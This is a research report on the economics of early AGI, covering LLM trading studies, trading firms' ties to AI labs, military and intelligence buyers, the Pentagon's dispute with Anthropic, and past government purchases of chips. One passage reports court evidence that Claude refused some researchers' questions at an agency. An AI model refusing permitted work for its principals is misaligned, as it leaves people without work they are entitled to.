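Trading firms rarely publish their methods, so most public evidence comes from academics who test general language models. Many of those tests have a serious flaw called data leakage. If a researcher uses a model trained on text from 2024 to pick shares based on news from 2021, the model may have memorized which companies did well. Its profits would then reflect memorization instead of prediction.

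*The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, found that models could recall exact values of economic indicators from before the end of their training data. Telling the models to ignore events after a given date didn't reliably work, and they could often identify a company even when the researchers had hidden its name. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that impressive returns in simulated trading tended to vanish after the model's knowledge cutoff. The safest test therefore uses only prices from after the cutoff, which leaves researchers with a short record for any new model.

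In an earlier paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang did find real predictive ability in such a period. ChatGPT classified news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, and its answers helped predict the next day's returns. The effect was stronger for small companies and after bad news. Shares in small companies cost more to trade, and profiting from a fall means borrowing shares to sell, so costs would take up much of the apparent profit. The strategy's Sharpe ratio also fell from over 6 in late 2021 to just over 1 in early 2024, as more investors adopted language models.

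Longer and broader tests are less encouraging. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested published strategies on over 100 shares across two decades, and most of their reported advantage disappeared. The models took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. In *StockBench* (2025), which used only recent prices, most models struggled to beat simply buying the shares and holding them. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices and found that those with high scores on a popular general ranking didn't necessarily trade better.

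Trials with real money have been small. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. The average result was a loss of about 28%. The ranking was probably mostly luck, since by the rule of thumb above it would take a year to distinguish even a strategy with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 2 from chance.

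All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. They also test something different from what trading firms do. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* explains that Jane Street and Hudson River Trading train their own models because general ones can't turn years of financial data into a two-minute price prediction. The success of those specialised models doesn't show that a general system would trade well.

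We also can't tell from the firms' revenues how much AI contributed. Hudson River Trading took in a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), but trading firms also earn more when markets are busy and volatile. Jane Street's record first quarter included gains on its stakes in Anthropic and CoreWeave.

### How trading firms affect AGI development

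Trading firms' purchases leave less compute for AI labs, but the effect is small. If the world's stock of AI compute triples each year, taking away 1.5% of it sets everyone else back about five days. Trading firms use this compute to train models that predict prices, and they keep those models private, so labs gain little from them directly.

The contracts may also help increase supply. Crusoe sought a loan for chips backed by its contracts with Jane Street, and the deal attracted interest in a funding round that raised over $3 billion. Crusoe also develops data centres for AI labs, including OpenAI's main site in Texas, so money it raises because of a trading firm could eventually help a lab.

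Some firms have started to trade computing capacity itself. McMurray reports in *The impending boom of compute trading markets* that Don Wilson, the founder of DRW, helped set up an exchange for it in 2025, and that Jump hired two specialists to run a trading desk in October 2026. If data-centre owners could sell next year's capacity at a fixed price, lenders would face less risk and might finance more building, but the market is still too new to tell whether this will happen.

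Trading firms also invest directly in AI companies. Jane Street bought $1 billion of CoreWeave shares along with its cloud contract, bringing its holding to about $1.44 billion, according to Business Day's *Jane Street in $6bn deal for CoreWeave’s cloud services* (2026). It has also backed the chip start-up MatX, as ServerNews' *Трейдинговая компания Jane Street закупит облачные ИИ-мощности CoreWeave на $6 млрд* reports. Such investments can matter a great deal to a start-up but make little difference to a lab as large as Anthropic.

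Competition for researchers may matter more, because a few people can have a large effect on a lab. New PhDs in machine learning typically earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at a trading firm, according to one recruiter. AI labs can offer company shares and public recognition. The Business Times reports that Hudson River Trading has lost several people to OpenAI and that others have left Two Sigma for Anthropic, while moves in the other direction are less common. Trading firms make researchers more expensive for the labs to hire, but they also pay to train more of them. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors over 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and G-Research funds 43 PhD students at British universities without expecting them to join the firm. Some of these people will probably join AI labs.

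High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund led by Liang Wenfeng, had by far the largest effect of any trading firm, through the lab it founded. By 2022 it had a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Liang has said that he was mainly curious about what they could do. In 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek to work on AGI. Trading profits funded the lab, so it didn't have to persuade outside investors. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used about $5.6 million of computing, not counting earlier research and experiments. After the R1 model followed a month later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought.

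DeepSeek published its models and explained many of its methods, so other developers could use them for free. High-Flyer had given it an estimated $420 million, about a fortieth of what Jane Street has promised to two cloud companies. How a trading firm uses its money can matter much more than how much it spends. But DeepSeek is only one success, and most of the dozens of rich trading firms have never tried to build a general AI system. XTX already has more than ten times as many GPUs as the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3, but to repeat DeepSeek's success it would still need the right researchers and an owner who wanted AGI for its own sake.

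### Whether the first AGI would trade in secret

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has suggested that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money quickly from a superhuman AI. He wrote that the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could" (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026). He thinks trading with it in secret would be more profitable than selling access to it.

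Trading could earn a lab enough to keep building without raising money from investors. Jane Street's first-quarter income and Hudson River Trading's second-quarter income total $27.5 billion. At that rate, a lab that somehow captured all of it would make $110 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion, and it wouldn't have to run its models for millions of customers. Even half of that would cover OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

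Capturing it would be much harder. A system could be superhuman at most cognitive work and still be unable to predict tomorrow's news, which moves many prices. The lab would also need market data, brokers and a trading operation, and other traders would become more cautious if they kept losing to the same firm. High trading profits alone wouldn't reveal AGI, since the Medallion fund made them for decades while its methods stayed private. But a frontier lab has many employees, investors and suppliers who would know something had changed, and a rival might announce a similar system within months.

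A lab that kept its AGI secret would also give up the benefits of announcing it, while its competitors went on raising money. If proof of AGI raised Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion by only 10%, the company's owners would gain $150 billion at once, more than the hypothetical lab would earn from a year of trading. Anthropic could then raise more money for compute and hire more easily.

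In the closest precedents, AI labs were open about what they had built. Anthropic announced Mythos while withholding it from the public, and DeepSeek gave its models away despite belonging to a hedge fund. Neither had built an AGI, so a lab with a much bigger advantage might behave differently.

A lab could also trade on the knowledge that it had AGI. Before announcing it, the lab could buy shares in chipmakers and bet against companies whose work AGI would replace. The system wouldn't need to predict prices, and the lab could trade far more of large companies' shares over several weeks than in a day. It might break insider-trading laws, depending on whose information it used and what it had promised its partners. It would also have a reason to reveal the AGI soon after trading, because the bets would pay off only once other investors knew.

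## Militaries and intelligence agencies as early buyers

A lab that built AGI in secret would probably want to make money from it eventually. Militaries and intelligence agencies don't need to make a profit and are used to keeping valuable technology secret, so they might pay for an early AGI system well before it made commercial sense. The US military has adopted commercial AI quickly since 2025, but its known contracts with AI labs are tiny compared with what the labs earn from other customers.

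### Why a state might pay early

Fear of a rival is the most obvious motive. In the race models described earlier, a state may accelerate because it expects its rival to, even if both would prefer a slower pace. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made a similar argument in January 2026 when he said the security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Many companies would wait for a more reliable product, but anyone who accepts Hegseth's argument has a reason to buy an early AGI system while it still makes mistakes.

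An army also doesn't have to earn back what it spends, and the possible savings are large. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) cites an estimate that the US war with Iran, which began in February 2026, cost an extra $34 billion to $42 billion. Saving 5% of that through better planning would have been worth about $2 billion. However, the military would struggle to prove such a saving because wars are rare and no two are alike, whereas a trading firm with a fast strategy learns within weeks whether a system works.

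The most valuable uses are in intelligence, cyber operations, planning and targeting. Intelligence analysts receive more images, video and intercepted messages than they can study. Since 2017 the Pentagon has used Project Maven to detect objects in images and video and point analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws and respond to an attack faster than people can. Planners can use it to compare many ways of moving troops and supplies.

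AI can shorten the time between spotting a vehicle and deciding whether to attack it. But an early system's mistakes matter much more in targeting than in trading, because a mistaken strike can kill civilians or a country's own soldiers. We should therefore expect militaries to use early AGI first for work that people can check.

Much of the public evidence of benefits comes from this kind of work. MeriTalk reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon AI task force, said an AI agent had cut one Army cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Neither official is a neutral judge, and the time saved doesn't measure the quality of the work.

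Savings like these don't justify spending on the scale of AGI development. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would do the work of about 140 full-time staff, worth roughly $20 million a year at $150,000 per person. A military would spend tens of billions on AI only if it expected a large advantage in war or feared that a rival would get one.

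### US adoption since July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security missions. AI agents carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions. The Pentagon had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, campaign planning, logistics and data collection.

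That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website intended to give over 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials also planned to add Anthropic's Claude until they got into a dispute with the company.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a six-page strategy for an "AI-first" military. Breaking Defense reports that it centres on seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) also lists projects to improve simulations and deploy AI agents faster. One project is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years". GAO reports that the strategy set new deadlines and called for models without usage policies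 that might limit lawful military applications.

The number of people using GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Michael's remarks in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). That is over 40% of the department's workforce. The figure doesn't show how often people used it, and may include people who asked Gemini only one question. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more of their tools on classified networks.

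On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order requiring rapid adoption of AI and stronger cyber defences across the government. Three days later, he issued a memorandum directing every part of the national security system to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil at the end of August. By October it also had a "Super Intelligence Office" to get AI tools to troops quickly. The change was smaller than the name suggests, because existing programmes continued under it, according to a press text in Soldier Systems (2026).

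On 27 October Michael ordered a study of how the department could use commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk reports that an advisory board will examine what buildings and computers suppliers need, how they can reach customers' data, and whether purchasing rules suit commercial services. The board will also consider whether one security approval could cover several parts of the military and the intelligence agencies. The study must begin by 26 November and finish within 12 months, unless the department extends it. If the trend METR has measured continues, frontier models will be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the end of those 12 months.

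### What slows adoption down

Most of the AI software that military commands use competes for money with training and maintenance. Lackey explains that commands usually pay for it from operations and maintenance accounts, which Congress funds one year at a time. The Iran war drained those accounts months before the end of the fiscal year. The head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training.

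In late June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion to replace munitions, but nothing specifically for the AI software that Trump's directives called for. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. Lackey wanted Congress to add a separate budget line for AI software. Part of the administration's 2027 plan also depended on about $350 billion of extra defence funding, which leading Republicans in Congress said was unlikely.

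Lackey writes for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and, as he acknowledges, would gain from a dedicated budget line. A command can also buy AI without one, so the lack of a dedicated line doesn't mean that spending will stop. His argument is stronger for specialised planning software than for general chatbots, because the largest AI companies can afford to sell chatbots to the government at a discount. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

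Security rules also cause delays. GenAI.mil's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved for sensitive unclassified data, but classified work is done on separate networks. A supplier has to install its model on approved computers there, get approval for the whole system, and bring in each update without connecting the network to the internet. AI also makes it harder to decide what is secret. A Broadcom executive told an industry conference that a model could combine maintenance schedules, equipment data and deployment plans to work out which units were vulnerable, even if no single document revealed it.

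Even on unclassified networks, the military's tools can be much less useful than commercial ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official says that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil couldn't read the official's email or connect to other software, and the official couldn't build agents with it. This is one person's experience, and a different team was teaching sailors to build agents that summer. But if the official's experience is common, 1.5 million users may be getting only a small part of what frontier models can do. AFCEA quotes Stanley, from the department's AI office, as saying it is "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go."

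Federal buyers also have trouble learning from earlier purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 purchases by several departments, including Defense. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, agencies weren't systematically collecting what they learned about contract terms and testing. One office may therefore spend months on a problem that another has already solved.

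### The October 2026 GAO review

GAO's October review shows how the Pentagon tests and oversees AI projects in practice. GAO asked officials from ten parts of the department about one project each. Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper article about the review, describes these seven uses:

| Organisation | What the AI does |
|---|---|
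| Army | detects and tracks enemy drones from a new infantry fighting vehicle |
| Navy | recognises targets from uncrewed vessels |
| Special Operations Command | lets drones from different manufacturers work together |
| Cyber Command | combines data from many sources, using agents and a large language model |
| Marine Corps | helps small units make decisions when they can't contact headquarters |
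| Intelligence organisations | finds military objects in satellite images and video |
| Space Force | tracks objects in orbit and tells disguised weapons from debris |

From these descriptions, only the Cyber Command and Marine Corps projects look much like an early AGI system. Most of the others recognise particular objects or coordinate machines. A better frontier model might help these projects indirectly, for instance by writing software, but the military could fund them for years without giving a frontier lab any money.

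The survey asked whether each team followed the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which are nonbinding principles from a 2021 memo on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply them, and some projects were at an early stage. The next table shows three less reassuring answers reported by KJZZ. The last column shows what the 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects would be if GAO had picked the ten at random.

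| Answer | Officials | Possible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The project's requirements didn't align with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| The official didn't know if anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. GAO also selected the projects, so we can't use even these intervals to infer what the rest are like. The first answer is ambiguous too, because a team that looks hard for risks is more likely to find some than a careless team.

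GAO's findings about the whole department don't depend on this sample. The office responsible for the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that more cooperation could have eased. GAO recommended a written charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but hadn't made either change by 22 October.

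Weak oversight might speed up purchases because fewer people can object, but troops may then refuse to rely on systems that nobody has tested properly. In its 2022 policy, the Pentagon assumes that responsible practices speed up adoption by giving people reason to trust AI. In September, three Democratic senators complained that the government had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

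### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's largest known conflict with an AI supplier was about who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic wanted contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that frontier models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own. The Pentagon held that it must be able to use software it buys for "all lawful purposes". It also feared that a model might refuse to help during an operation and people could die as a result.

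In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic sued and won one of its two cases. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under one of the laws, which requires a risk from an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy.

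On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent because the second law covers a risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court decided that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge thought the second law, too, required malicious intent. By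 mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the lead in AI changes so often. He also said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own decision, so his claims are weak evidence about which model is best. But the switch shows that the military could replace a leading lab within about six months.

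A state can damage a lab much more through its legal powers than by cancelling its own orders. A large manufacturer that does some defence work may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep it out of a few projects. The court decisions limit this pressure, since contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Despite the dispute, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose more than ninefold between November 2025 and October 2026, although we can't know how fast it would have grown otherwise.

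The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had similar models and would sell them on terms it accepted. If one lab had AGI years before the others, its refusal to sell would leave the military without the technology, and the government would have a much stronger reason to force the lab to supply it. In February 2026, Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority.

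### Frontier models compared with drones

Totals for "military AI" can be misleading because they often include drones, ships and other partly autonomous machines. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft. That is nearly 17 times the combined maximum value of the four contracts from July 2025, which may take more than a year to pay out. A drone needs motors, sensors, radios and often explosives, and its AI has to run on a small chip, so most of the requested money would do little for AGI research.

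Other money goes to companies that build military software on top of AI models. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of its Maven contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, to about $1.3 billion through 2029. Palantir can pass some of this money to AI labs whose models its software uses, but the contract's maximum value doesn't show how much.

The next table compares these amounts with the labs' revenue. The Pentagon doesn't publish what it pays for GenAI.mil, so the table uses an estimate that assumes an ordinary business price of $30 per user per month.

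| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four AI lab contracts from July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion in total |
| Paid accounts for 1.5 million GenAI.mil users | $0.5 billion a year |
| Paid accounts for the whole workforce of 3.5 million | $1.3 billion a year |
| Palantir's Maven contract | up to about $1.3 billion through 2029 |
| Autonomous systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion |
| Combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI | $131 billion a year |

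If the Pentagon paid the full value of all four contracts in one year, it would spend the equivalent of 0.6% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue in October. A paid chat account for every soldier and civilian employee would bring in about 1% of that revenue. Agents could cost far more than chat accounts because they can work for hours on their own. Even so, known military purchases of frontier models would have to grow more than tenfold to help the labs expand much faster.

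The US government could afford to be a major buyer of AI. Its defence budget is about $1 trillion a year, so 5% of it would equal OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. During the Cold War, the US military was a major early buyer of computer chips, when the commercial market was still small. Commercial customers already spend so much on AI, however, that the military would have to spend far more to have a similar influence, unless private funding fell sharply.

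### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies may have even more reason than armies to buy early. A system that reads foreign-language messages or studies satellite images is useful every day, even in peacetime. Analysts can also test it on past events whose outcomes they know, as long as the system didn't learn those outcomes in training. They therefore get feedback faster than commanders do, though less of it than a trading firm gets.

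Cyber intelligence may offer the largest early reward. An agency could use software flaws like those that Anthropic's Mythos model found to enter a rival's computers, or it could warn its own country's companies about them. In 2024 Crowdfense, a firm that buys flaws and sells them to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. At $5 million each, 100 comparable flaws would cost $500 million, but prices would probably fall if AI made flaws easy to find. A flaw also becomes much less useful once another model finds it and the manufacturer fixes it, so the agency would mainly be buying a lead of a few months.

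Intelligence agencies have used commercial technology on secret networks for over a decade. In 2013 the CIA agreed to pay Amazon up to $600 million for a private cloud. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4, by then 14 months old, on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, although it still needed official approval for use. At the current pace of progress, a similar delay would give agencies a model that could handle tasks only a tenth to a quarter as long as the newest models can.

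Some of the agencies' AI spending isn't on frontier models. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, announced a contract of up to $708 million for people to label objects in images. AI systems learn from these labels to recognise particular aircraft or missile launchers. The contract's maximum value is nearly as much as the four 2025 contracts with AI labs combined, but the labelling mostly improves specialised systems.

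Suppliers seem to expect much more demand. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, including on networks for secret and top-secret work. If agencies don't use the capacity, Amazon will bear the loss, though it could probably rent some of the chips to other customers. The plan doesn't show how much agencies have already agreed to spend.

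### China's military purchases

China's leaders have made AI part of their military planning. The government said in its 2019 defence white paper that warfare was moving towards greater use of AI. Researchers can study some of what the People's Liberation Army buys because it publishes many of its contracts and requests for bids.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. Many of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles, and others covered intelligence analysis, maintenance and electronic warfare. The estimate predates ChatGPT and includes some drones and vehicles, which the US comparison above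 separates out, so it isn't directly comparable to the $800 million in US contracts with AI labs.

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou found that state-owned defence companies and research institutes still won the most contracts, but universities and younger private companies also won many. This suggests that the PLA is drawing on civilian AI, as the Pentagon does. Contract counts don't measure how much money went to companies that develop general models.

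The PLA can also use powerful models without funding their development. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they built from Meta's open-weight Llama model. In July 2026, C4ISRNet reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train defence systems. DeepSeek's models are also free to download. If the PLA can adapt these models cheaply, it has less reason to pay for its own frontier lab, at least until foreign labs stop selling or publishing their best systems.

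US officials often cite Chinese competition as a reason to move faster, but the public contracts show only that the PLA wants AI for many purposes, not how close it is to using an early AGI system. Some of the projects will fail, and others may never leave the laboratory.

### What secrecy hides

The United States publishes its total intelligence budget but almost no detail. For fiscal year 2024 it reported $76.5 billion for national intelligence programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones, or about $106 billion in total. Even 2% of that would be over $2 billion, far more than the known contracts with AI labs. China discloses less, and both countries' most sensitive purchases are probably missing from public records.

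Public records also don't show how well classified systems work. An agency might keep a failed project secret to avoid embarrassment and a successful one to protect its advantage. Officials who praise military AI in public can choose which examples to describe. Companies may be unable to correct a false impression because their contracts forbid them to discuss classified work.

A project large enough to overtake the frontier labs would be hard to hide. By the earlier cost estimates, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $55 billion, about half of the US intelligence budget for 2024. It would also need a large power supply and a noticeable share of the world's advanced chips. A 50-megawatt centre would cost less than $3 billion and be much easier to hide. An agency could use it to run existing models for many analysts, but it would be too small for training runs that could compete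 with the labs' largest.

A secret agreement with a frontier lab would be easier to conceal than a government project to build AGI. The lab could use computers it already owned to give an agency access to an unreleased model. A payment of $300 million for a year's access would be less than 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice it in the company's accounts.

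## Earlier first buyers, funding cuts and investment busts

Today's military contracts are too small to help frontier labs much, but in 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold. Integrated circuits, or chips, combine many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. The government's orders probably sped up their development. In other cases, government funding had less effect or stopped suddenly.

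### Missiles, moon rockets and the first chips

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958. He had no government funding, although he knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all funding research on miniaturisation, but had backed other designs. The Army spent $26 million on one of these, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics (Slomovic, 1988).

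The government had more influence as a customer. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both needed light, reliable electronics and would pay a high price for them. By 1965 Minuteman was using more chips than Apollo, according to the Computer History Museum.

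The table's figures for sales and government purchases come from Slomovic, and the prices from a 1971 study of the industry by the economist John Tilton.

| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
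| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government bought more every year, but commercial demand grew faster. The government's exact share in each year is uncertain. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives 55% for 1965 instead of 72%, and 10% for 1978.

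Prices fell largely because manufacturers learned by producing. Mowery reports Tilton's estimate that costs dropped 20% to 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips sold in 1962 and 134 million in 1968, which implies the price fell about 23% per doubling.

We can use the same figures to estimate how much government purchases sped up chip production. If manufacturers had sold only the chips that civilian customers actually bought, they would have taken about eight months longer to reach the total output they had achieved by the end of 1965. The delay shrinks to about five months if the government paid twice as much per chip as other buyers, as it did for semiconductors in the late 1950s, because it would have received fewer chips for its money. The true delay would probably have been longer, since civilian customers bought millions of chips only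 after the price had fallen, and few of them would have paid $50 each.

The government's buying practices also helped. The armed forces were willing to order from new firms, which received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors in 1959 but made 63% of the industry's sales. The military also required each supplier to arrange a second source, a rival that could make an identical chip, so manufacturers had to share designs and know-how. Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize, because Texas Instruments spent its own money trying to win it.

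The Pentagon tried to lead chip development again in 1980, when commercial customers already bought most chips. Its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme had a budget of about $200 million but cost nearly $900 million, and it failed to meet its objectives. Intel stayed out, partly because it feared that security rules would restrict commercial sales. By 1988 only one military aircraft was receiving the new chips. Even allowing for inflation, the programme cost far more than the $54 million the government spent on chips from 1962 to 1964, but manufacturers no longer depended on government orders.

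### Computers for codebreakers

US signals intelligence agencies, which intercept and decode foreign communications, were among the first buyers of large computers. Some companies refused their contracts after the Second World War because the machines were too specialised to be profitable and the work required security clearances. So in 1946 a group of naval officers founded Engineering Research Associates (ERA) to do the work.

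ERA delivered its ATLAS computer to the Navy's codebreakers in December 1950. It cost $500,000 according to Mowery, but nearly $1 million according to a National Security Agency (NSA) history. ERA hoped to sell a commercial version but built only one, because it was already developing a better machine. It built 20 of the successor, which it had also designed for codebreakers.

*Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) describes several other projects that helped commercial manufacturers. The NSA cancelled NOMAD, a machine for sorting huge amounts of data, after spending more than $3 million. But the contractor, Raytheon, used much of the design in a proposal for a commercial computer that led to Honeywell's first model. Some of Raytheon's engineers also left to found a company that sold circuit cards and small computers.

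More expensive projects didn't necessarily have more influence. In 1957 the NSA began LIGHTNING, a five-year, $25 million research programme that aimed to make computing a thousand times faster. It produced 320 patent applications and over 160 published articles. Snyder, who had worked for the NSA and wanted its contribution recognised, concedes that most later commercial computers relied on transistors and integrated circuits instead. HARVEST, a computer that IBM delivered to the NSA in 1962, cost more and ran more slowly than planned. The agency used it for 14 years, but IBM never sold a commercial version.

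Federal agencies together paid for 59% of computer research at seven large companies from 1949 to 1959. Even a fairly small government order could also decide whether a company produced a computer. When IBM decided to put its 650 into production, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the government, but it eventually sold 1,800. By 1966 the government had no more than 10% of the computers in the United States, and the NSA was starting to buy commercial machines as well as building its own.

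An early AGI system would be more like the IBM 650 than like HARVEST, because many other customers could use it. Agencies that bought one would help its developer most by accepting a version that other customers could also use.

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to develop machine intelligence and the chips and computers it would need. The plan called for $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The programme lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

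DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by promising the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, thought it was foolish to promise particular products when the research was so uncertain, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper's approach raised more money, but it also gave critics specific promises to check.

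DARPA bought researchers specialised computers for running Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. By 1986 nearly all the researchers wanted general-purpose workstations instead, which could also run Lisp and cost a third to a quarter as much. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* attributes the cheaper machines to commercial advances. The computers DARPA chose went out of date within about three years, whereas the Air Force and NASA had chosen chips that civilian customers later wanted.

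The purchasing programme shrank substantially during a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, was sceptical of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and cut AI research further. By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its emphasis from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

### Whether the AI winters followed recessions

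Researchers call the periods when funding and interest collapsed "AI winters". If recessions caused them, we would expect the cuts to begin during or soon after a downturn. The table compares the main cuts with the state of the economy.

| Cut | Main reason | Economy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | An official committee found that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate | Growing |
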